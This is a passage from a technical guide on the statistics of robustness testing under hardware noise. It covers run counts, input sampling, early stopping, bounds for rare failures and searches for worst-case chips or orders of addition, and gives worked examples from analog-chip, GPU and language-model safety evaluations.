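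Abedi and Brecht (2017), in *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments*, tested these schedules on real measurements. They took a month of hourly speed tests from Amazon's cloud servers and labelled some of them A and others B, although the two were identical. When they compared 20 consecutive runs of A with the next 20 of B, the 95% confidence intervals sometimes failed to overlap. They report that commonly used methods can make identical systems appear to differ by 38%. Running A and B in a newly shuffled order each round allowed fair comparisons throughout the month. Speed varies far more on a shared server than a robustness score normally would, but gradual changes distort both kinds of comparison in the same way.

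On an analog chip, shuffling is easy if both networks fit at once. Otherwise, the tester has to reprogram the chip at every switch, which introduces new programming errors and restarts the drift. In that case, the tester should shuffle the order of the programmings, start each test at the same time after programming and treat each programming as one independent observation.

One run can also affect the next. The chips that Raghav and colleagues tested draw power from a capacitor that slowly loses charge, so the team recharged it before every image in the accuracy test. Without recharging, two of the five chips worked reliably for only 70 to 100 operations in a row, while the others lasted for up to 500. Any test without such a reset should also shuffle the order of the inputs, because otherwise the last images will always be processed with the weakest supply.

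### Temperature can shift every repeat together

Temperature can cause false repeats even within a single day. In *Beyond Noise*, Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026) aimed a heat gun at BrainScaleS-2, a research chip that stores its weights digitally but multiplies with analog circuits. The chip warmed from about 40 °C to 90 °C in six minutes and cooled over the next ten. The team compared the chip's multiplications with exact results every ten seconds.

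Random noise shrank as the chip heated up, but the signal shrank more, so the noise rose slightly relative to the signal. Most of the damage came from systematic errors. Each output circuit's average error shifted by its own amount and in its own direction, usually away from zero. Ten passes at 80 °C would share those shifts and could all produce nearly the same wrong score.

Calibration is also part of the configuration. BrainScaleS-2 has adjustable settings that compensate for differences between its circuits, and Summ and colleagues tuned them separately at 40, 60 and 80 °C. Networks trained in simulation were most accurate near the temperature at which the chip was calibrated. Networks fine-tuned on the chip didn't always follow this pattern, and one, fine-tuned with the 60 °C calibration, stayed accurate across most of the temperature range. The study used one device, so it can't show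 whether another chip's circuits would shift in the same way.

Simulations of circuits that compensate for heat show smaller effects. In *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro for Multi-bit LSTM Accelerator* (2025), adding the errors expected at 70 °C lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 90.1%. In *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026), the standard deviation of the converter's error was 31% larger at 70 °C than at 27 °C, but the network lost less than 0.55% of its accuracy. Both accuracy results are for ordinary inputs, not adversarial ones.

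Temperature and the choice of chip can also change which configuration is better. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that adding noise during training was the most effective of several ways to prepare a network for noisy hardware, but only if that noise matched the noise in use. A network trained for one chip at room temperature might therefore do better than another network there but worse on a warmer chip. Testers should run both configurations on every chip and at every temperature in the study, rather than giving each its own chip.

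### The same design for GPUs and servers

Digital hardware has no programming noise, but a tester still has to decide what should differ between repeats. The tester can fix, vary or sample any condition. Fixing it limits the claim to one setting. Varying it means testing a few chosen settings and reporting each separately. Sampling it means drawing settings at random from those that occur in real use and treating them as a level in the nested formula.

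| Condition | Usual treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of GPU | Fix or vary | There are only a few types, and an average over them describes none of them |
| Software version and numerical precision | Fix, and test again after a change | An update can change every result at once |
| Batch size and server load | Sample | They change constantly and users can't control them |
| Batch contents | Sample, or fix if a check shows no effect | They matter on some systems and not on others |

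Sending the same batch to a deterministic server 1,000 times gives 1,000 identical results and a standard deviation of zero. For a service whose batches keep changing, these are false repeats, because they leave out the variation caused by the changing batches.

Load can cause the same problem less obviously. Suppose load makes a model's ASR vary between hours of the week with a standard deviation of 1 point, and runs within an hour vary with a standard deviation of 0.6. Fifty runs in one quiet hour appear to have a standard error of 0.08 points, but it is 1.0 if they are used to estimate the ASR for the whole week. Ten runs, each in a different randomly chosen hour, have a standard error of 0.37. If the tester compares two models, both should run in each of those hours, in random order.

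Sampling conditions from typical traffic is wrong if the attacker can choose them, for example by waiting for a quiet hour or filling a batch with their own requests. The tester should then vary the load deliberately and report the ASR under the conditions that most favour the attacker.

Outside testers often can't see which GPU or software version handled a request, and a provider may change either during the study. They can still record the time and the stated model version, and include the same small set of control prompts in every session. If the answers to those prompts change abruptly from one day to the next, they should analyse the runs before and after the change separately.

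## Calculate how many runs and how many inputs are needed

The number of repeats a test needs depends on how much the scores vary and how precise the answer has to be. Testers rarely know the variation beforehand, and according to *Product and Process Comparisons*, a chapter of NIST's statistics handbook, there is no correct number without that information or an assumption in its place. Testers usually start with a pilot, a small first batch of runs, to get a rough estimate of the variation.

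A "run" here means whatever repeat the claim requires, so for a claim about a chip in general each run needs a fresh programming.

### From a pilot to a target precision

The 95% confidence interval for a mean extends t · s/√n on either side of the mean, where s is the observed standard deviation (SD), n is the number of runs and t is the multiplier from Student's t tables. The table below gives this half-width in units of the observed SD. Its last column gives a 95% interval for the true SD, assuming the scores follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution.

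| Runs | Half-width of the interval for the mean | Interval for the SD, as a multiple of the observed SD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.80 to 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.88 to 1.16 |

The first few extra runs help most, because they shrink the multiplier as well as s/√n. Going from three runs to ten cuts the half-width by 71%. Halving it from there takes about 30 runs in total, and halving it once more takes over 110.

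Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the SD. In a NIST example, a supplier claims that the resistivity of its silicon wafers has an SD of no more than 10 units. A sample of ten wafers has an SD of 13.97, about 40% above that limit, but the test statistic of 17.56 only just exceeds the 16.92 needed to reject the claim.

This matters for planning because the number of runs needed depends on the square of the SD. The ten invented scores in the first section had an SD of 0.686 points, so the 95% confidence interval around their mean of 62.0% has a half-width of 0.49 points. To reduce that to 0.3, the tester solves t · s/√n = 0.3 with the large-sample multiplier of 1.96 and gets 21 runs. The multiplier for 21 runs is slightly larger, so the tester recalculates with it, as NIST advises, and the answer settles at 23. But the true SD could plausibly be between 0.47 and 1.25 points, which would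 require between about 12 and 70 runs.

A two-stage rule allows for this uncertainty. The tester keeps the pilot's own multiplier, 2.262 for ten runs, and calculates the total once:

n = (2.262 × 0.686 / 0.3)² = 26.8, or 27 runs

The tester then makes 17 more runs and reports the mean of all 27, plus or minus 0.3. If the scores are normal and independent, this procedure gives an interval that contains the true mean at least 95% of the time, whatever the true SD is. A pilot whose scores don't vary, for example because no input ever failed, has an SD of zero and can't be used this way.

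### Detecting a difference between two configurations

Comparing two configurations takes more runs, since both means are uncertain. The standard formula for the number of runs of each is

n = 15.7 × (SD / difference)²

The difference is the smallest one the tester cares about. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the configurations are equally robust, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the chosen size. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, rounded the constant to 16 to make it easy to remember.

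The formula assumes the SD is known, so it gives slightly too few runs. Adding one run per configuration corrects most of the error. For a difference of one SD, the formula gives 15.7 runs per configuration, and the exact calculation in JMP's *Example of the Two Sample Means Calculator* (2020) gives 17. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends the exact calculation when there are fewer than about 30 per group, as in most hardware tests.

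Detecting a difference of half an SD takes 64 runs of each configuration, and detecting a quarter of an SD takes 253. With ten runs each, you can detect a difference of about 1.3 SDs, and with five runs each, about 2. If the SD is 0.69 points, as on the invented chip, you can reliably detect a gap of 0.9 points with ten runs each, but you need 31 runs each for a gap of half a point.

If the rival is deterministic, only one side varies, which halves the main term. The first section compared the chip, at 62.0%, with a deterministic rival at 62.3%. Detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about 43 runs of the chip. Ten runs would detect it roughly one time in four.

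The tester should decide what difference would change the choice of configuration and put that into the formula, rather than the difference seen in the pilot. The pilot difference is noisy, and if it is large by chance, the study will be too small.

### Runs and inputs reduce different errors

Everything so far treats a run's score as a single number. But each run adds up results from many inputs, and a different set of inputs would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two effects for language-model tests, and the same formula works for attacked inputs on noisy hardware. With N inputs and k passes of each,

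variance of the mean = (between-input variance + within-input variance / k) / N

The between-input variance measures how much the failure probabilities p_i vary across inputs. The within-input variance is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), a term that is zero for an input that always gives the same result and largest for one that fails half the time. The formula assumes that the noise affects each input independently.

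Suppose an attack on 1,000 inputs always succeeds on 400, never succeeds on another 400, and succeeds on half of the passes for the remaining 200. The mean attack success rate (ASR) is 50%. The between-input variance is 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.20, and the within-input variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the tester could find more inputs of the same kind, the standard errors in percentage points would be:

| Inputs | Passes of each | Total passes | Standard error for new inputs | Standard error for the same inputs |
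|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.58 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.43 | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 1.02 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

For a claim about inputs in general, ten repeats barely help, cutting the standard error from 1.58 to 1.43. Even infinitely many would only cut it to 1.41. Using the same 10,000 passes to run ten times as many inputs once each cuts it to 0.50. For a claim about only these 1,000 inputs, the between-input variance doesn't contribute to the standard error, and ten repeats cut it by more than two-thirds.

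NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the agency's guide to AI evaluation statistics, calls these two targets generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both targets are valid, but a tester who wants to know how well a chip will perform on next year's attacked images needs the wider interval, which is the one for generalized accuracy.

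In a common case between these two, a tester saves time by attacking a random subset of a fixed test set, as the IBM team did with 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in its hardware-in-the-loop attacks. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) handles this case by multiplying the between-input variance by the fraction of the test set left out. In the example with ten passes, a 10% subset gives a standard error of 1.36 points for the full test set, only slightly below the 1.43 points for new inputs.

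Repeats help more when more inputs give different results from run to run. If the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in one of Miller's examples, using two passes instead of one cuts the variance by a third, using four cuts it by half, and no number of passes can cut it by more than two-thirds. In the example above, where 80% of inputs give the same result on every run, repeats can cut the variance by at most one-fifth.

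The inputs also have to be independent. Testers of language models often reword one harmful request many times, and a model that refuses one wording tends to refuse the others. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Grouping the questions by passage gave a standard error of 1.34, while treating them as unrelated gave 0.44. By that measure, the 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones.

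### Repeats matter more in comparisons

When two configurations run the same inputs, an input that is easy to attack on one is usually easy to attack on the other. Much of the between-input variance then cancels, and the noise within inputs makes up more of what is left. Miller's formula for the number of inputs in such a test is

N = 7.85 × (ω² + W_A/k_A + W_B/k_B) / difference²

where ω² is the variance of the difference between the two failure probabilities, W_A and W_B are the within-input variances, and k_A and k_B are the numbers of passes.

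Miller applies it to 198 inputs whose probabilities are spread evenly and have a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. Running each input ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. However, Miller uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the two probabilities, and the correct value is 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so the case for repeats is slightly stronger.

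In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared language models this way on many tests and found that noise within questions usually exceeded the paired noise between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest statistically significant difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests of whether answers are correct, so a tester should check whether the pattern also holds for attacked inputs.

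### Estimate the spread from individual inputs

The within-input variance also gives the run-to-run spread, without comparing run totals. If the noise is independent across inputs, dividing the within-input variance by N and taking the square root gives the spread, which is 0.71 points in the example. Wang compares the two methods by simulating five runs of 100 questions, where each question has an even chance of success. The variance calculated from the five totals was about 500 times as variable as the one calculated question by question, which means it is typically off by about 70% rather than 3%.

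Two runs are enough for a useful estimate. An input with failure probability p_i gives different results on two runs with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), so you can estimate the within-input variance as half the share of inputs whose result changes. If 100 of 1,000 inputs change, the variance is 0.05 and the predicted spread is again 0.71 points. One run is not enough, because it can't separate noise from real differences between inputs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use a language model as judge, scores everything three times for this reason.

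### When the noise is shared

The shortcut fails if one random event affects many inputs. Wang points out that it works for random choices made separately for each question, but not for the random seed used to train a model, which shifts every answer. A programming error on an analog chip behaves like a training seed because every input passes through the same wrong weights.

Comparing the predicted SD with the SD of the run totals shows whether the inputs share noise. With ten runs and independent noise, the observed SD should fall between 0.55 and 1.45 times the prediction about 95% of the time. If the predicted SD is 0.71 points and the observed SD is 2 points, the inputs share noise. The ten runs can reveal programming noise only if the hardware is reprogrammed before each one.

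A rougher check is possible when published results give only a mean and an SD. If noise is independent across inputs, the run-to-run SD can't exceed √(A(1 − A)/N), where A is the mean score and N is the number of inputs. Lammie and colleagues report an accuracy of 80.87% after one week in their drift simulation, with an SD of 0.62 points. If they used all 10,000 test images, independent noise could account for an SD of at most 0.39 points. The excess probably comes from programming errors and drift that affect many images at once.

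Shared noise adds the programming term from the nested formula. Testing more inputs doesn't reduce that term, and it makes an interval that ignores the term less likely to contain the true value. Suppose programming shifts the score in the example by a random amount with an SD of 1 point, and the tester programs the chip once and runs each input once. With 1,000 inputs, an interval that leaves out the shared noise contains the true value about 90% of the time instead of 95%. With 10,000 inputs, the interval is much narrower and contains the true value only 62% of the time.

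Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in language-model tests, where the shared sources of error are the choice of judge and the wording of the instructions. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included these sources. *Ask Which, Not How Good* calls running more items "futile" against disagreement between judges.

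### Splitting a fixed budget

More inputs are usually the better purchase for a claim about inputs in general. But each new input needs its own attack, and an attack can take far longer than a scoring pass. The best number of passes per input is

k = √( (within-input variance / between-input variance) × (cost of one attack / cost of one scoring pass) )

In the experiments on diffusion defences by Du and colleagues, one attack took 13 minutes and 50 scoring passes took 27 seconds, so an attack took as long as 1,444 passes. With the variances from the example, k = √(0.25 × 1,444), or 19. In 24 hours of computing, a tester could attack 110 images and score each once, which gives a standard error of 4.8 points. Scoring each image 19 times leaves time for 109 images and lowers the standard error to 4.3 points. Scoring each one 8 or 50 times would work almost as well.

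If the attacks need no work to build, as with a ready-made list of harmful prompts, the formula gives a k below 1. The tester should then run as many different prompts as possible once each, and repeat some of them to measure the noise. If the claim covers only a fixed set of inputs, the tester has to attack all of them, and should use the rest of the budget for repeats, including a few reruns of the attack with new seeds.

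Repeating every question by habit can give larger errors than planning the runs from a pilot. Messing compared ways of using the same number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan based on a 30-question pilot. The plan was to add questions first, because they were the largest source of variance, and then to add different wordings of the instructions once no questions were left.

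In a safety test with 141 responses, the judges were the largest source of variance. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using three judges, all five wordings and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original and cut the error by only another 5%.

For a fixed set, a tester can also give more passes to the inputs whose results vary. *Position* (2025) recommends running a pilot on every input, then adding passes in proportion to each input's SD. In the example, the results for 800 of the 1,000 inputs never change. Spreading 10,000 passes evenly across all the inputs gives a standard error of 0.22 points, while putting them all on the other 200 would give 0.10.

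However, a short pilot often misses rare failures. An input that fails on 2% of passes will show no failures in a five-pass pilot 90% of the time, and so get no further passes. If it gets 50 more passes the other 10% of the time, and the tester pools these with the pilot, its estimated failure rate will average about 0.4% across both cases, a fifth of the true value. To avoid this bias, the tester can use the pilot only to allocate passes, give every input at least a few new passes, and calculate the score from the new passes alone.

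### How many repeats published tests use

Lammie and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions to compare the effect of different noise sources on accuracy, but only ten to measure ASR. Part of the reason must be that measuring ASR takes more work, since it requires an attack. The two numbers also suit different claims.

The accuracy experiment found a difference in SDs between non-recurrent and recurrent noise. With ten runs per condition, such a difference is statistically significant only if one SD is about twice the other, while with 1,000 runs per condition a ratio of 1.06 is enough. The ASR experiment compared averages. Ten repeats can be enough for that if the effect is large, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of recurrence smaller than about 1.3 SDs.

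Language-model tests have often used a single response per prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Larsen tested how reliable such results are by sending 876 harmful requests, without adversarial rewording, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures with five random seeds. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across settings.

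For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated how often a smaller sample agreed with the most common label from all five seeds at the same temperature:

| Temperature | Agreement with one response per request | Agreement with three responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends one response at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The percentages are somewhat too high, because the smaller samples come from the same five responses used as the standard. If a model refuses a request exactly half the time and otherwise complies, one response doesn't help predict the others, but it will still match the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time.

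The table shows only how many responses are needed to label each individual request. A test that reports only an average ASR needs fewer. One response per request gives an unbiased estimate of that average even at temperature 1, whereas majority labels count every request that succeeds on a minority of tries as a failure.

Some of the changes in Larsen's labels came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer all five times to 154 requests, but the judge labelled the answers to 9 of them inconsistently. Labels changed on 81 requests at that temperature, so the judge was responsible for at least 9 of those. For Llama, the judge was inconsistent on only 1 of the 643 requests with identical answers. The agreement percentages in the table come from a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, which ran at temperature 0.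 The two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels.

In the Qwen results at temperature 0, the wording differed between seeds for 82% of requests, probably because of rounding differences in batches, but the label changed for only 9%. A tester who counts changes in wording would therefore plan far too many repeats for a test that scores only refusals.

The number of repeats needed depends on the test. Three responses are plenty for Llama at temperature 0, but too few to label individual requests reliably at temperature 1. Ten runs can distinguish configurations that differ by 2 SDs, but are almost useless for detecting a difference of 0.25 SD.

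### Stopping early without fooling yourself

A tester can monitor the results and stop once they are precise enough, rather than fixing the number of runs in advance. This is called sequential stopping, and it can save a lot of computation. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that does this for language-model tests. The program recalculates the uncertainty interval as results arrive and stops repeating an item, or a whole task, once the interval is narrower than a chosen width. It can also stop when the interval is barely shrinking.

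Pilditch tried early stopping in nine settings, most with 200 items and ten repeats of each. The program ran every test to the end and recorded where it would have stopped, so both scores came from the same data. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The early and final scores differed by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most.

A robustness test may save less, because it may need a narrower interval than Pilditch's target of 5 points. An interval one-fifth as wide needs about 25 times as many independent observations. The program also assumes that the order of the results carries no information, which is false on a chip whose weights are drifting, so the tester still has to shuffle the inputs and configurations. For scores below 1%, the program treats the interval as five times its actual width, to avoid stopping before a rare success appears. None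 of the nine settings scored low enough to trigger this safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately.

Stopping when the interval is narrow is very different from stopping when the result looks good. Suppose a customer requires a robust accuracy of 62.5%, and the chip's true mean is 62.0% with a run-to-run SD of 0.69 points. If the tester averages ten runs, the chip will pass about 1% of the time. If the tester checks the average after every run and stops as soon as it reaches 62.5%, the chip will pass about 32% of the time, usually on the first or second run.

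Comparisons have the same problem. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when two configurations are equally robust. If the tester repeats that test after each of ten equal batches of runs and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises to about 19%, and it rises further with more batches.

Even a stopping rule based on interval width can end the test too soon if it is applied after too few runs. With three runs, the sample SD is less than a quarter of the true SD about 6% of the time, which makes the interval much too narrow. Before the first run, the tester should therefore write down a minimum number of runs, such as ten, a target width, and the maximum number of runs the budget allows. If the interval is still too wide at the maximum, the tester reports the wide interval.

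## Deal with failures too rare for repeated runs to find

The calculations so far need some failures to count. If an attacked input never fools the model during a test, the usual formula gives a confidence interval of zero width. The true failure rate may still be high enough to matter to an attacker who can try thousands of times.

### What a test with no failures can prove

Suppose an input fails on each pass with probability p and the passes are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n passes is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, so the tester solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and gets

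p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this limit for small clinical trials in which no patient has a side effect. For samples larger than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a simpler approximation, 3/n, known as the rule of three.

| Passes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure probability | Chance that this many passes would reveal a one-in-1,000 failure |
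|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Over 99.9% |

Ten clean passes are weak evidence that rare failures are absent, because a tester needs about 3,000 passes to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000.

The n in the formula has to count independent tries at whatever causes the failure. If 1,000 attacked inputs go through ten runs each without a failure, the average failure rate over those 10,000 passes is below 0.03%. But each input was run only ten times, so any one of them could still fail on a quarter of passes. If a tester programs an analog chip once and then makes 1,000 clean passes, those passes test only one set of programming errors. With n = 1 the upper limit is 95%, so 19 out of 20 programmings could contain a failure.

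### Orders of addition that repeated runs missed

On a GPU, an unlucky order of addition can cause failures too rare for repeated runs to find. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2025) compares the failures that repeated runs find with those that the worst order could cause.

They began with a simple classifier that multiplies 1,000 input numbers by 1,000 weights, adds the products and picks one of two classes according to whether the total reaches a threshold. They chose inputs whose exact total lies on the threshold, so that rounding alone decides the class. All but one of the weights were equal, which by their account left 1,000 orders of addition to check instead of 1,000 factorial.

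When they simulated every order, the totals fell within about ±3 × 10⁻⁹ of the exact value. In 1,000 real runs on an NVIDIA H100, the range was ±0.9 × 10⁻⁹. They also moved away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹². Some simulated order could still change the class up to 2,400 steps away, but the real runs stopped changing it at 700. A tester who relied on the 1,000 runs would have called everything beyond 700 steps safe.

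These shifts are surprisingly large for 64-bit arithmetic. If the inputs were around 1 in size, rounding could move the total by only about 10⁻¹³, so either the inputs were much larger or the arithmetic was less precise than the paper states. The gap between simulated and real runs is still informative, but it does not prove that the GPU would ever use the missing orders, because the simulation treats every order as possible. However, other work on the same GPU can shift the results, so runs on an otherwise idle device may not cover what happens on a shared one.

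The second experiment used graph neural networks, which classify each item in a graph by combining information from the items linked to it. The standard software does this with atomic additions. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained 100 copies of a ten-layer model on Cora, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations. The copies started from the same weights and seeds, but they could end up different because training also uses atomic additions.

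They tested the models on 500 inputs in three ways:

- with software that always adds in the same order
- with the standard software, over 10,000 inference runs, counting an input as wrong if any run got it wrong
- with a learned ordering, which a gradient search chose separately for each input to make the loss as large as possible

The learned ordering works much like PGD, except that it changes the order of addition instead of the pixels. The search represents the order as a grid of adjustable numbers, improves them over 1,000 steps, and converts the result into a valid order. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 500 for some of the attacks tested.

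| Attack | Size of the change | Fixed order | 10,000 ordinary runs | Learned ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 405 ± 9 | 405 ± 11 | 402 ± 8 |
| PGD | 0.001 | 348 ± 9 | 348 ± 9 | 348 ± 9 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 326 ± 9 | 326 ± 9 | 309 ± 8 |
| One-step version of PGD | 0.1 | 340 ± 9 | 340 ± 10 | 321 ± 16 |
| Attack that shrinks the lead over the runner-up class | 0.01 | 316 ± 9 | 316 ± 10 | 298 ± 21 |
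| Random noise | 0.1 | 402 ± 9 | 402 ± 9 | 383 ± 18 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over the 100 trained models, so a figure of 9 means a standard error of only 0.9.

In every row, the 10,000 ordinary runs gave the same average as the fixed order. The learned ordering lowered that average by up to 19 inputs, or 3.8 percentage points. The paper states that ignoring the hardware can overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%, which is more than any percentage-point drop in its table. Under PGD, the learned ordering made no difference at 0.001 but lowered the average by 17 inputs at 0.01. The paper describes random noise as minimally affected, but its row has one of the two largest drops.

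By the zero-failure bound, an input that survives 10,000 independent runs has a failure probability below 0.03% under the same conditions. The extra failures therefore matter mainly if an attacker can make very many attempts, or if the GPU will run in conditions the test didn't cover. The true worst case could also be lower than the values in the last column, because a gradient search can miss the worst order.

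If a bell curve is fitted to runs on one device, its tail may not give the right rate of rare failures on another. In their earlier study of GPU sums, Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that the mean and spread of the error depend on the numbers being added and on the GPU family. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) adds that many analyses treat rounding errors as independent, although researchers have rarely checked this on real GPUs.

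### Spend the extra passes near the decision boundary

Rare failures, like common ones, should cluster near the decision boundary. In the linear experiment, no order of addition changed the class once the input was 2,400 steps from the boundary. Inputs where the model's scores change unusually fast should also be at risk.

Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026), in *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, found that an image's curvature helps to identify such inputs. Curvature is how much the loss gradient changes when the image shifts very slightly, averaged here over ten random directions. The researchers sorted images by curvature into ten equal groups and ran them on a simulated analog chip. They counted a failure when the network classified an image correctly on digital hardware but incorrectly on the chip.

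For the network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 0.14% of images in the lowest-curvature group failed, compared with 3.4% in the highest. For the deeper ResNet-50, the figures were 2.67% and 29.74%. Curvature was much less useful when the noise made the network fail on nearly every image. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, 97.76% of the lowest group failed and 99.3% of the highest. High-curvature images were often blurred, partly hidden or taken from an odd angle.

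These images were not adversarial, and each simulated chip was programmed only once. The percentages therefore show how many images failed under one set of programming errors, not how often a single image fails over repeated passes. A tester using curvature to plan an attack test should first check in a pilot that it also predicts failures on attacked inputs.

A tester can give risky inputs more passes if the final calculation corrects for the extra passes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacked inputs have high curvature and fail on 2% of passes, while the other 900 fail on 0.01%. The average failure rate is 0.209%. If the tester gives each risky input 100 passes and each of the others ten, the expected total is about 201 failures in 19,000 passes. Dividing 201 by 19,000 gives 1.06%, five times the true rate, because the risky inputs supplied more than half of the passes.

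The correct method is to calculate the rate within each group and weight it by the group's share of the inputs:

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.01% = 0.209%

This plan has a standard error of 0.017 points for these 1,000 inputs, compared with 0.033 if every input gets 19 passes. The low-risk group still needs some passes because the tester could be wrong about which inputs are risky. If its 9,000 passes produce no failures, the zero-failure bound limits the group's average failure rate to 0.033%, so the group can add at most 0.03 points to the overall rate.

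The tester should group the inputs before the scored passes begin, using curvature or the lead of the correct class on a digital copy of the model. Moving an input into the risky group because it failed during scoring would bring back the bias of using the same passes to allocate effort and calculate the score.

### Search for the worst chip

Hardware errors can also combine in ways that random testing almost never produces. Roy, Yoo and colleagues at the University of Illinois studied this in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026). They simulated optical processors running networks that predict physical quantities such as pressure. Each simulated device had 32 properties, including the alignment of its optical parts, that could vary within a tolerance.

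They tested 120 trained models on 1,000 random devices each, then searched for a device with a larger error. One search method was PGD, applied to the device's properties instead of to an input. For every model, the search found a device whose error was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest error among the 1,000 random devices. The search used 16,256 evaluations per model. For 24 models, uniform random testing with the same number of evaluations still did not find an error as large.

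None of the 1,000 random devices was as bad as the one found by search, so the probability of drawing such a device at random is at most 0.37%, at a slightly stricter confidence level than in the table above. This bound does not limit how large a bad device's error can be.

Nuclear engineers commonly make 59 random runs and use the worst result as a safety limit. Because 0.95^59 is just under 5%, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of cases fall below that limit. For 11 of the optical models, the error in average pressure stayed within 1% in this test and on all 1,000 random devices, but exceeded 1% on the device found by search.

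The Illinois study tested ordinary inputs without physical devices, and used representative tolerances rather than measured ones. A search also ignores probability, so it may find a device that a factory would almost never make. The search result is useful if a customer wants a promise about every device within the specification, but much less useful for estimating how many devices will fail.

*When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap for chips that compute inside memory. They searched for the most harmful combination of small weight errors that careful programming still allows. The worst combinations made some networks wrong almost 100% of the time. Random simulations came nowhere near that error rate, even after 100,000 runs, when the average accuracy seemed to have settled.

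Because such combinations may be extremely rare, Qin and colleagues suggest a more practical target, the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of chips reach. Random testing can estimate this because a sample of 299 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst 1%.

A search can show that a bad chip exists, but not that it has found the worst one. Showing that requires a mathematical upper limit on the error, which is hard to get for analog hardware. The Illinois team calculated one for two of their models. With tolerances shrunk to 0.5% of their normal width, the limit was at most 9% above the highest error they had found. At full width, it was more than 600 million times too high. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this difficulty by proving that deciding whether a network stays safe under every allowed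 error in its weights is among the hardest problems in a class with no known efficient general method.

### Limits that hold for every order of addition

Errors on digital hardware are easier to bound because each rounding error has a known maximum size. But most software for proving robustness analyses the network as if it used exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that on a platform where the order of addition varies, a proof has to cover every result that could occur, however rarely. It shows that even limits calculated carefully for one order can exclude the result that another order produces.

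Checking only the worst order of additions would solve this, but that order is hard to find. Adding the largest numbers first doesn't always give the lowest total. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general, which would mean that no known method can always do it quickly. In 2025 they knew of no verifier whose guarantees held when the order could vary.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, avoids the search by using a limit that holds for every order. Apart from a tiny allowance for numbers near zero, the error in a sum of n products is at most

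((1 + u)^n − 1) × S

where S is the total size of the products, ignoring their signs, and u is the largest relative error in one rounding. For 1,000 products, the limit is 0.006% of S with 32-bit numbers and 63% of S with 16-bit numbers.

The method certifies an input if, for every rival class,

lead > L · ε + E

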